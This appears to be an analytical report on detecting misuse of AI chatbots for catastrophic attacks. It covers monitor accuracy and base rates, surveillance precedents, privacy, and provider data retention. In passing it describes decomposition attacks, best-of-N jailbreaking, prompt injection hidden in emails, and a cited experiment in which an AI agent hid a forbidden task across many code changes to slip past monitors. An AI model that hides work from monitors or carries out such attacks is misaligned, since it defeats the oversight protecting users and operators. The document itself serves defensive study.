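The larger model had an F1 score of 82.9 per cent on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and 79.3 per cent on ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to an open-source chatbot. Both sets concern general content moderation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would detect someone planning a biological attack. F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful content, which is far lower in live traffic than in these sets.

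OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples can still be more accurate than a model reasoning directly from the policy, and that reasoning is slow and expensive. It therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner only after the user has received a reply. A late check can still lead to action, but it cannot stop that reply.

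The reasoning is not always a reliable explanation either. OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, such as statements that do not match the policy the model is supposed to apply. A reviewer might therefore accept an incorrect flag because the explanation is persuasive.

Accuracy may vary by language too. On a general-knowledge test professionally translated into 14 languages, the larger model scored 85.3 per cent in Spanish and 60.2 per cent in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI notes that the test does not directly measure classification. Still, an operator should check whether Yoruba speakers get more false flags before relying on the model to judge their messages.

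### Projects split across many requests

Neither of these methods detects decomposition attacks well, because each request in such an attack looks innocent on its own. According to *Magnet* (2026), the main weakness of current detection is that it assesses each session without using information from earlier ones.

Keeping more history is not enough. In an experiment that Pramod and colleagues cite, an AI agent hid a forbidden task across many changes to a piece of software. Monitors that only received more of the history missed it, while one that kept a running record of suspicion caught it. *Magnet* also reports that compressing the history along a single dimension works badly, because irrelevant material can obscure the signal. It proposes tracking what a user has enabled the system to produce over time, rather than relying on guesses about intent.

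This could catch a patient attacker who never states a bad purpose, but it would also flag honest scientists. A vaccine researcher may build up much the same capabilities as someone developing a weapon, as Anthropic's chikungunya case showed. If the detector doesn't assess intent, someone has to find out why the person wants the capability, which means checking their identity and affiliation or reading their conversations.

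Simpler signals can also link attempts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for repeated variations on a request the system has already refused, and for sudden changes in a session's apparent topic. But people also rephrase harmless questions, especially when a classifier has refused them by mistake, so a biologist who tries again after a false positive would also trigger the detector for repeated attempts.

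### The misuse monitoring benchmark

The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues tests whether monitors can detect a harmful project split into several requests within one conversation, but not across several sessions or accounts. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of conversations with AI agents. The split-request transcripts are based on 582 harmful projects and 583 harmless ones from an earlier dataset, which contained only the users' messages. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tools. A harder version mixes harmless requests in among the harmful ones.

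Gemma 4 also acted as the monitor, with false alarms limited to 10 per cent. It caught 78 per cent of the harmful projects when it received only the agent's current message, and 96 per cent when it read the whole conversation. This supports looking beyond single messages, although a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would overwhelm reviewers on a real service.

Timing was much worse. The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The best monitor raised its first flag inside this window in only about half the transcripts, and the one with 96 per cent recall did so in 17 per cent. Almost all the mistimed flags were early. The 21 that the researchers examined often concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened. An early flag gives the operator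 more time to prevent an attack, but it puts someone under suspicion on weaker evidence.

Another 2,828 transcripts cover prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks did little better than chance at separating successful attacks from failed ones. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead, it caught 99.7 per cent of the successful attacks within the same 10 per cent limit. The user is the victim in these cases, so an operator that treats every harmful conversation as evidence against the account holder will blame some people for what an outsider did.

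The benchmark also includes 1,644 "refusal twins", each of which begins like one of the harmful transcripts but has the agent decline the harmful request. Of the twins where the agent refused at what would have been its first harmful step, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent on most models. A monitor that judged the intent of the conversation rated the refusal itself 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion on all but the smallest model. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because the agent was about to prevent the harm anyway.

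When a user asks for something harmful but the conversation would have ended safely, whether a flag is correct depends on the monitor's purpose. If the monitor is meant to stop harmful actions, the flag is useless and may interrupt the conversation needlessly. If it is meant to find people who attempt misuse, the flag may be correct. The operator has to choose between these purposes before it can measure the monitor's error rate.

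A high score on this benchmark would not show that a monitor can stop a determined attacker. The users in the transcripts do not adapt to avoid detection, and one model wrote every reply, so the transcripts are probably more uniform than real conversations. AI models labelled where harm began in the split projects. In a check on 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message 67.5 per cent of the time. The timing results are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold using the same transcripts they used to score the monitors. Setting it on separate transcripts reduced Gemma's share of well-timed flags by about 12 percentage points on average.

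### Recall in live traffic

Companies have the real conversations that academic researchers lack, but they do not know how much misuse those conversations contain. To calculate recall, the share of misuse its system catches, a company would need to know how many cases the system missed. It could look for them by reading a random sample of unflagged accounts, but if five in every million were used for catastrophic misuse, its staff would have to read about 200,000 accounts to expect to find one, which would be a serious intrusion on users' privacy.

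A less intrusive way to measure recall is to test the monitoring on people whose purpose the operator already knows. Anthropic planned to run its offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they end, on people in its bug bounty programme, whom it pays to find jailbreaks. The company could then check how many of them the monitoring identified, without reading strangers' conversations. But bounty hunters have no strong reason to hide what they are doing, so the results might overstate how well the monitoring would detect someone planning an attack.

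Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat its month of tests on live traffic, although outsiders can rerun an academic benchmark once its data are public. Most of the evidence about real users therefore comes from companies with an interest in showing that their safeguards work. Their reports include unflattering results, such as the false positives on biology questions, but the companies choose what to measure and when to publish.

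### Human analysts and software

None of these tests had human analysts and software judge the same conversations, so the results cannot show which is more accurate. They do show some ways the analysts' errors are likely to differ from the software's.

Software is more consistent than a large team of people in that it applies the same version of the same rules to everyone. But a language model can give different scores to the same text, and Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores per message for most of their models. Analysts also disagree about ambiguous cases, and one analyst's standards may drift over a long shift. The bigger difference is that a prejudiced or careless analyst harms the people whose files they handle, while a badly drawn rule in a classifier affects every user in the same position. The operator can also correct such a rule for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with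 its biology classifier.

Analysts do better than classifiers when the relevant evidence is outside the conversation. They can check whether a security firm exists, ask a customer about a contract, or notice that several accounts belong to one organisation. In the chikungunya case, a classifier blocked the request, but finding the platform behind it took an investigation. This context can clear an innocent user, but investigators have to learn more about that person to get it.

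There is too much traffic for people to read all of it. If an analyst needs two minutes for each exchange, reading a million exchanges would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 people working one eight-hour shift. Reading only the 5.5 per cent that Anthropic's probe escalated would take about 230 people one shift. Reading the 0.05 per cent that the full system marked for refusal would take about 17 hours, or one shift for two or three people.

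This division of labour spares most users from having a stranger read their messages, and staff from reading large amounts of disturbing material. But reviewers cannot catch misuse that the software fails to flag. They may also start dismissing flags too quickly after seeing mostly false alarms, or defer to the software when short of time. To find out how much reviewers' judgement adds, an operator could give them a mixture of flagged and planted conversations without the software's scores, then compare the reviewers' and the software's decisions with what the operator already knows about the planted cases.

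## Setting the alarm threshold when real plotters are rare

Because real plotters are so rare, reviewers see mostly false alarms even when the monitoring software is very accurate. Suppose a service has 10 million users, and ten of them are plotters, people using it to prepare a mass-casualty attack. A monitor with a recall of 99 per cent should flag nearly all ten. If its false-positive rate, the share of innocent users it flags, is 0.1 per cent, it will also flag about 10,000 innocent users. That rate is a generous assumption, since Pramod and colleagues let the monitors in their benchmark flag up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations.

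### From recall to precision

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the monitor's precision:

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. The top line is the share of all users who are plotters and get a flag. The bottom line adds the innocent users who get one. With ten plotters in 10 million users, p is one in a million, so:

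precision = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

The monitor flags about 10 plotters and 10,000 innocent users. Although it correctly clears 99.9 per cent of innocent users, 99.9 per cent of the people it flags are innocent. Even so, a flag raises the chance that someone is a plotter about a thousandfold, from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

Better recall would hardly improve precision, since the monitor already catches nearly every plotter. Precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate, f. For half the flags to be true, the share of users correctly flagged, pr (the base rate times recall), must equal the share wrongly flagged, (1 − p)f. This gives f ≈ 0.00000099, or about one in a million. When recall is high, reaching that precision requires a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate.

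The operator could lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor would miss more plotters. If the scores of plotters and innocent users follow two bell curves of equal width, cutting false positives from one in a thousand innocent users to one in a million would reduce the share of plotters caught from 99 to about 75 per cent. Among ten million users, ten of them plotters, the monitor would then flag seven or eight plotters and about ten innocent people. Real scores probably overlap more, because some innocent people, such as vaccine researchers, do almost exactly what a plotter would do.

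It would also be hard to verify such a low false-positive rate. If a monitor flags none of n innocent users, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would have to run the monitor on about three million users known to be innocent without flagging any of them.

The operator also does not know how many plotters there are. The monitor raises about 10,000 flags if there are none and about 10,010 if there are ten. The total typically varies by about a hundred by chance, so the operator cannot tell from it whether there are any plotters.

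A monitor with a low error rate per message can also wrongly flag a large share of its users. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of messages, about the share of queries that Anthropic's latest system marked for refusal. If the errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages in a year would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). In practice, errors probably cluster on people who keep writing about the same sensitive subjects, so the monitor would flag fewer people than this calculation suggests, but would flag them more often.

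### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second reviewer, human or automated, examines every flagged account. The reviewer confirms 95 per cent of the plotters and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent users. About 9 plotters and 100 innocent users remain:

9.9 × 0.95 ≈ 9.4

10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Examining 10,000 accounts raises precision from about 0.1 per cent to 8.6 per cent, so roughly one in twelve of those still flagged belongs to a plotter. It also slightly raises the chance of missing a plotter, and at half an hour per account it would take one person 5,000 hours.

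This gain requires the two stages to make independent errors. The reviewer's 1 per cent error rate has to hold for innocent users whom the first monitor has already flagged, who are likely to be the hardest cases. Suppose one in ten of the false flags comes from something that misleads both stages, such as a legitimate request that looks just like a plotter's. The reviewer then wrongly confirms all 1,000 of those people and 1 per cent of the other 9,000.

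| Arrangement | Plotters flagged | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Second reviewer with independent errors | 9.4 | 100 | 8.6% |
| Second reviewer who shares a tenth of the first monitor's false positives | 9.4 | 1,090 | 0.9% |
| First monitor alone, with false positives at one in a million | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Two language models may well share mistakes of this kind, especially if they were trained on similar data. Differences in design help somewhat, as with Anthropic's probe and classifier, but both still rely on the same text. A reviewer who confirms that a user works at a vaccine laboratory has new evidence, which makes the second stage more independent of the first but also more intrusive.

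### Searching databases for terrorists

American experts argued over the same arithmetic after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government considered searching commercial and official records for patterns that might reveal terrorists. Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, opposed the idea in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006).

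Searching a population for terrorists is like screening it with a medical test that detects 99 per cent of cases of a disease and wrongly reports it in 1 per cent of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing 300 million people would find 297,000 cases but would also send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Terrorists are far rarer than that, so a search for the 19 hijackers of September 11 with the same error rate would have produced about three million suspects, almost all of them innocent. Investigating them would have taken staff away from real leads.

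Their other main objection was that software had no pattern of past attacks to learn from. Card companies train fraud detectors on many thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen only once every few years and differ from each other. If the software instead flagged any unusual behaviour, terrorists could avoid detection by behaving normally.

Jonas and Harper illustrate this with a real search. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. That is a precision of 0.4 per cent, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

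Hijackers were about 66,000 times as common on the list as in the whole population, so investigators with limited time would reasonably start with such a list. But the other 1,195 people on it had taken no part in the attacks, and some were there partly because they were Muslims.

Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA had linked two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, to al-Qaeda, and al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. In late August 2001 the FBI assigned one agent to search for al-Mihdhar, and that agent had never handled a counterterrorism lead. Human investigators had the information they needed but failed to follow it up.

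Monitoring only existing suspects helps because it raises the base rate. Suppose tips and investigations lead the police to 1,000 people, five of them plotters. The monitor from the worked example would flag all five and only one innocent person, for a precision of about 83 per cent. But it would miss the other five plotters, whom nobody had reported, and anyone listed because of prejudice would face extra scrutiny.

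Kim Taipale, who ran a policy research centre, answered these arguments before the US Senate Judiciary Committee in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted the arithmetic. In his example, a classifier that is 99.9 per cent accurate searches 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists, and flags 2,997 of them along with 299,997 other people. But he said nobody would build a system with a single classifier and act against everyone it flagged. A real system would begin with a higher-risk group, apply an inexpensive test, and then use more accurate and more intrusive tests on fewer people at each stage. It could also follow connections from confirmed cases to find people an earlier stage had missed.

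Taipale also thought that software could learn from acts that come before an attack, which are more common than attacks. These include identity theft, buying weapons and attending training camps. Harper (2007), who testified at the same hearing, argued that false positives would put law-abiding Americans under investigation for entirely innocent behaviour.

Taipale's design is essentially the second reviewer again, so how well it works depends on how independent its stages are. He cited early research in which several stages greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody, but said that researchers still had to test this in real systems. A provider that limited the starting group to people who ask about dangerous biology would raise the base rate, but that group would also include the innocent people whose work most resembles a plotter's.

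The objection that software has no examples of plotters to learn from applies only partly to chatbot monitoring. A request for help making a nerve agent is much stronger evidence of a plot than a flight booking is, and a company can write thousands of example requests. But these examples contain only what their writers expect plotters to say. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warns that simulated data cannot show whether a method works in the real world, and that investigators rarely know for certain who in a database is a terrorist.

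The council's committee mostly agreed with Jonas and Harper about fully automated searches. It concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was not feasible and should not be a goal of technology development. But it saw a use for software that looks for specific patterns analysts have reason to think are threatening, as long as the results only help people decide where to investigate, and it added that human judgement can dramatically reduce errors. The committee also said that a programme must do more than improve on doing nothing. By that test, an operator cannot justify monitoring just because it might catch someone.

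### What telephone records yielded

For years the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not what people said. Before an analyst could search them from a "seed" number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that the number was linked to terrorism. The search returned every number in contact with the seed, then the contacts of those numbers, and then their contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to more than a million people. Officials started with a suspect, but by the third step the base rate of plotters had probably fallen close to that of the general population.

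The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives the most thorough public account of what the programme achieved. The board, an independent US agency whose members received classified briefings, identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

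The board did find some value in the programme. The programme supplied extra leads about the contacts of known suspects, although these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. It could also save investigators time by showing that a foreign plot had no American connection. The board doubted that saving this time justified collecting everyone's records, since the benefit arose when there was no threat to the United States.

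The board looked for any concrete difference the programme had made to any investigation of a threat to the country. That test is much easier to pass than stopping an attack, since even a useful programme aimed at very rare attacks could go seven years without stopping one.

An earlier NSA programme, Stellarwind, gives a rough figure for precision. An FBI review, described in Government Technology's *What's the Evidence Mass Surveillance Works*, found that only 1.2 per cent of Stellarwind's leads between 2001 and 2004 were useful, and none after that. Useful leads were those that made a substantive contribution to identifying a terrorist or a potential informant, so not all of the 1.2 per cent pointed to terrorists. According to Roll Call's *Declassified Report Questions Value of Warrantless Wiretaps* (2015), government inspectors found that secrecy had made the programme less effective,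 and that many intelligence officials later struggled to name an attack it had stopped.

Public claims about these programmes were much more favourable. The Week's *Is the NSA's data snooping actually effective?* discusses an often repeated figure of 54 disrupted plots. Senator Patrick Leahy reviewed the classified list and concluded that the programmes had some value but the figure was badly exaggerated. People who run surveillance have an incentive to overcount their successes, and so do AI companies when they report the misuse they have stopped.

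### Scanning for child abuse images

Automated scanning has a longer record in the search for images of child sexual abuse. American platforms report suspected cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes those that concern Germany to the German federal police, the BKA. *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), released by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner against child abuse, counts 205,728 of these reports in 2024. Of these, 106,353 concerned possible crimes under German law, and the other 99,375, or 48 per cent, did not. The irrelevant share was about 50 per cent in 2023, based on 89,336 relevant reports in a Bundestag paper and a total of 180,287 in a BKA chart.

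These percentages show how much irrelevant material reaches the police. BKA staff have to look at the reports to sort them, so they probably see many legal private pictures each year. The percentages do not measure how often the software was wrong, because an image may be illegal in the United States but not in Germany, and some reports may come from people rather than scanning.

About half of these reports are relevant, compared with one flag in a thousand in the worked example. This is partly because the crime is much more common than plotting a mass-casualty attack. It is also because scanners often compare files with images already identified as illegal, and a match is much stronger evidence than a suspicious sentence. A provider looking for people plotting biological attacks should expect much lower precision.

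The reports also help to solve crimes. The BDK, a German detectives' union, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with material that providers detected automatically. Yet the union opposes a law that would force providers to scan private messages, because of its effect on the right to confidential communication. heise online's *Sexual abuse* describes BKA officials as already overwhelmed and reports that the agency passed cases to state authorities only about 16,000 times in 2024. Several reports can concern one person, so the gap between the 106,353 reports and the 16,000 referrals isn't simply a measure of error.

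In August 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times how a single false positive had affected a father in San Francisco. A nurse had asked him for photographs of his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor to review remotely. His phone backed the photographs up to Google, whose software flagged one. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, his photographs and his phone number. The police obtained his data from Google under a search warrant and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

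Under Google's usual procedure, a staff member would have checked the picture before the company reported it. That person would have seen the same image as the software, without the messages to the doctor that explained it, so the human review was not an independent second check. The police had the context and cleared him.

### A threshold for each action

The father's case was serious because one flag led to a closed account and a police investigation. The same mistake would have harmed him very little if Google had simply declined to back up the photograph. An operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each action it might take.

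Let q be the chance that a flagged user is a plotter, B the good done by acting against a real plotter, and C the harm done by acting against an innocent user. Acting does more good than harm on average when:

qB > (1 − q)C

which is the same as:

q > C / (B + C)

If stopping one plotter is worth a million wrongly refused answers, refusing makes sense whenever the chance that the user is a plotter exceeds one in a million. The first monitor's flag is right one time in a thousand, so it easily justifies a refusal. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as 100,000 wrongly refused answers, the police should visit only when the chance exceeds about 9 per cent. A flag from the second reviewer in the worked example falls just short of that threshold. It raises the chance to only 8.6 per cent, even if the reviewer's errors are independent of the first monitor's.

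These weights are invented, and they assume that both actions stop the plotter, though someone who gets a refusal may try again. A bigger problem is that anyone who sets B high enough, for example by imagining an attack that kills millions, can justify sending the police to thousands of innocent people for each plotter they find. The formula is therefore useful for comparing mild actions but shouldn't be enough to authorise severe ones.

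Taipale would use data-mining results to decide whom to investigate further, but never as proof of guilt or as an automatic trigger for serious consequences. The National Research Council's committee would not allow an arrest, a search or a denial of rights based on such a result alone. Under the same limits, an AI provider could let a classifier block an answer by itself, but would need further evidence about the particular person before banning them or reporting them to the police.

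Refusals can also do more harm when an operator adds them up. Suppose it closes any account with ten refusals in a month. A biologist who asks about the same virus every day could reach ten because the system repeats the same mistake. These refusals are not independent, so together they are hardly stronger evidence than the first.

### Who bears the errors

The false-positive rate for some groups can be far above the average. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million users are biologists, and the monitor wrongly flags 18 per cent of them, close to the rate at which one of Anthropic's early classifiers blocked harmless graduate-level biology questions. If the overall rate is still 0.1 per cent, biologists receive about 3,600 of the 10,000 false flags, and the monitor wrongly flags only about 0.06 per cent of everybody else. An innocent biologist is then about 280 times as likely to be flagged as another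 innocent user.

Even if half of the ten plotters were biologists, only about one in 730 flagged biologists would be a plotter. The higher base rate of plotters among biologists would hardly make up for the monitor's higher error rate on them.

Security researchers have much the same problem, but those with an employer or client can show authorisation, and biologists can name a laboratory. A novelist who wants to write a convincing poisoning has nothing similar to show. Plotters can also claim to be writing fiction, so a monitor can't ignore a request just because it looks like part of a story. The National Research Council considers it more intrusive to infer people's intent from what they read or search for than to assess what they are able to do, for instance from the materials they have bought. Applying that distinction, a provider could refuse to give the working details of a poison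 without treating the novelist's interest in poisons as evidence of intent.

A monitor may wrongly flag speakers of less-tested languages more often without anyone noticing. By the rule of 3/n, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless conversations in a language, with none flagged, to show that the false-flag rate in that language is below 0.1 per cent. It can easily collect that many in English or Spanish, but perhaps not in Yoruba. OpenAI's open-weight moderation model did much worse in Yoruba on a general-knowledge test. The operator could get more examples by translating English conversations, but these might not resemble what Yoruba speakers write.

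Some people will respond by avoiding the monitor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected people with lawful but sensitive work to give up some contacts or go to great lengths to hide them once they knew the government kept their call records. Taipale saw avoidance as an advantage for investigators, since attempts to escape detection can themselves be detected. But a biologist tired of refusals may also use a second account or disguise the purpose of a question, and if the monitor treats this as suspicious, its earlier false positives will cause new ones.

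The errors of human-run surveillance also fall unevenly, often on people officials already distrust. Asher's list put Muslims under suspicion because a person chose religion as a criterion. An AI monitor can develop a similar bias without anyone intending it, if its training examples link a language or region with danger. The operator can check for this by running identical harmless requests with only the language or stated nationality changed. A police officer's hunches would be hard to test this way.

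## Deciding who may read conversations, and for how long they are kept

Software scans every user's conversations before a reviewer opens the flagged ones. If this scanning invades privacy, it needs its own justification, even when no employee reads the conversations. Otherwise, an operator can scan as much as it likes and only has to restrict what its staff may read.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

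Richard Posner, then an American appeals court judge, defended the National Security Agency's interception of communications in "Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis", a Washington Post article of December 2005. There was far too much material for people to read, so computers first searched it for names, telephone numbers and other signs of intelligence value. Posner made the best-known argument that such a search cannot invade privacy, which is that a computer is not a sentient being. He added that the search protects privacy, since it keeps most private material away from intelligence officers.

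The second point is stronger. American law requires police who tap a telephone to minimise their interception of irrelevant calls, but an officer has to hear part of a call to learn that it is irrelevant. A program could discard such a call without anyone hearing it.

In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018), the philosopher Kevin Macnish reached a similar view by defining privacy more carefully. Suppose you leave your diary in a café and return to find a stranger holding it, unopened. On the "control account" of privacy, you lost some privacy as soon as you could no longer decide who read the diary, but on the "access account", which Macnish prefers, you lost none because the stranger learned nothing. He concludes that mass collection still does harm, but that the harm is not a loss of privacy until somebody looks at the data.

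Even on the access account, Posner's conclusion follows only if nobody receives information from the software, and the purpose of a monitor is to pass information on. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made this reply in the Guardian in 2014 by comparing computers with dogs. People don't mind a dog watching them undress, because it won't remember the details and can't tell anyone. A computer can store the details and pass them on, whether or not it is sentient. By this test, a classifier that blocks an answer and keeps no record is almost as harmless as the dog, but one that adds a suspicion score to an account is not.

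An operator also uses a classifier to find out something about every user. Similarly, if an employer has a secretary open the staff's letters and report only those that mention a trade union, the employer has intruded on everyone whose letter the secretary opened, including those who never wrote about a union.

Schneier argued in Slate in 2023 that AI makes this more serious. He distinguishes surveillance, such as recording where people go and whom they call, from spying, which means listening to what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, but spying still needed people to understand the conversations. Language models remove that limit because they can summarise conversations and answer questions about them. The searches Posner defended could find a telephone number, whereas a language model could list everyone who had criticised their manager.

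Someone may also open a stored record later for reasons unrelated to the original scan. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero data retention.

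Posner is right that having a stranger read one's conversations is a harm in itself and that automation spares most people from it. The other harms of monitoring depend on what the software records, what it looks for and who receives the results, so an operator has to justify and limit these too.

### Self-censorship

People who believe someone is watching may stop asking lawful questions, even if no one would have read them. False-positive rates don't measure this harm, because these people never send the questions.

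The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's monitoring. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, examined monthly views of 48 English-language articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. In *Chilling Effects* (2016) he used an interrupted time series, a method that checks whether an event changed the level or direction of a trend:

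yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the number of views in month t, T is the month of the leaks, and Dₜ is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. The coefficient β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop, β₃ measures any change in slope, and εₜ is the part the trend does not explain. Views fell by roughly a fifth, and their trend changed from rising to falling. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

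This is good evidence that something changed for these subjects, but Penney could not randomly assign some readers to hear about the leaks, so other news may have affected interest in terrorism. The data also do not show why any particular reader stayed away. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Their finding makes fear of surveillance a more likely explanation, although the size of the effect remains uncertain.

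Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) ran a randomised experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on or share it. The reminder mainly discouraged people who thought that their opinion was unpopular and that surveillance was justified. Public support for a monitoring system is therefore weak evidence that it does not harm debate. However, the participants only said what they would do, and only about one post.

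All three studies concern monitoring by a state. It is more useful for AI providers to know whether people mind being monitored by software less than by humans, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *It's only a computer* (2014), which supports Posner, Gale Lucas and colleagues had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Participants who believed a computer was running the interviewer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed sadness more openly, than those who believed a person was controlling it.

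Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) found the opposite when the watcher was judging people's work. In one experiment, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either an AI system or a research assistant monitored them. About 30 per cent of those monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7 per cent of those monitored by the assistant. Across the experiments, people felt they had less autonomy when an algorithm monitored them, and in one experiment they also produced fewer ideas.

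The two results are compatible because the computer listened to people in the first study and evaluated them in the second. A monitored chatbot does both, so people may tell it things they would not tell a doctor, then become more guarded once they learn that it also scores them. A provider could measure this effect by recruiting volunteers, randomly varying how prominently it explains its monitoring to them, and asking them afterwards which lawful questions they avoided.

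### Anthropic's thirty days

How long to keep conversations became a commercial dispute in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on its most capable models, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives "best-of-N jailbreaking" as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Monitoring software can detect the pattern only if it still has the earlier attempts.

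The length of storage limits which attacks the software can connect. If an attacker sends one request every d days, a store that covers W days holds at most

⌊W/d⌋ + 1

of them at any time, where the brackets mean rounding down. The median harmful project in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark had seven requests. At one request every five days, all seven could just fit into a 30-day store. At one a fortnight, the store would never hold more than three. Keeping conversations for a year would catch the slower attacker, but a thief or a court could then reach about twelve times as much material about everyone else.

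An operator could delete the text of conversations and keep only a short running record of suspicion about each user. This would reveal much less, but a note that someone has asked about dangerous viruses forty times is still sensitive.

Under the June policy, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log records each access, and Anthropic says reviewers cannot suppress or change it. This is better than a paper file that an officer can read without leaving a trace, and it matters because intelligence staff have used such access for private ends. But the log can deter abuse only if someone checks whether reviewers had a good reason to open each conversation.

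The software deletes conversations after 30 days unless it has flagged them or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. Someone flagged by mistake can therefore have their conversations read by a reviewer and then stored for longer. When plotters are rare, almost all flags fall on innocent people, so keeping every flagged account's conversations until someone cleared the account would mean storing mostly innocent people's conversations. Deleting flagged conversations that nobody has reviewed by a fixed deadline would limit this.

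Anthropic expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The policy did prove unpopular. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, a supplier can hold data for 30 days, but only with a lawful basis, a contract and limits on how it uses the data.

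Anthropic later explained the problem in more detail. A company that gives another supplier its sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Many businesses must also follow rules about who may read privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. They could accept a person reviewing flags only if that person was on their own staff.

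From 1 September, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention until it had a replacement ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the real-time classifiers still apply to these customers and that Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse. But without stored conversations, Anthropic cannot look for patterns over several weeks, which was the reason it gave in June for retaining them. It accepted this gap, at least for a time, to keep these customers.

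### Keeping the provider's staff out

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said that Anthropic's June policy was meant to give it enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert.

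Because OpenAI receives only a flag's category and severity, its staff may have to judge an account without knowing what it contains. A flag marked "biological, high severity" could describe a weapons project or a vaccine company's normal work. An innocent company can clear itself on appeal, but only by giving up some of its privacy. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle false positives.

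The promise that nobody at OpenAI will read the content also has conditions. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, after telling the customer in writing. It can then use one of two other arrangements:

- Under "Private Retention", OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages, and nobody reviews it unless the law requires them to.
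- Under "Safety Retention", OpenAI's staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. The company can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

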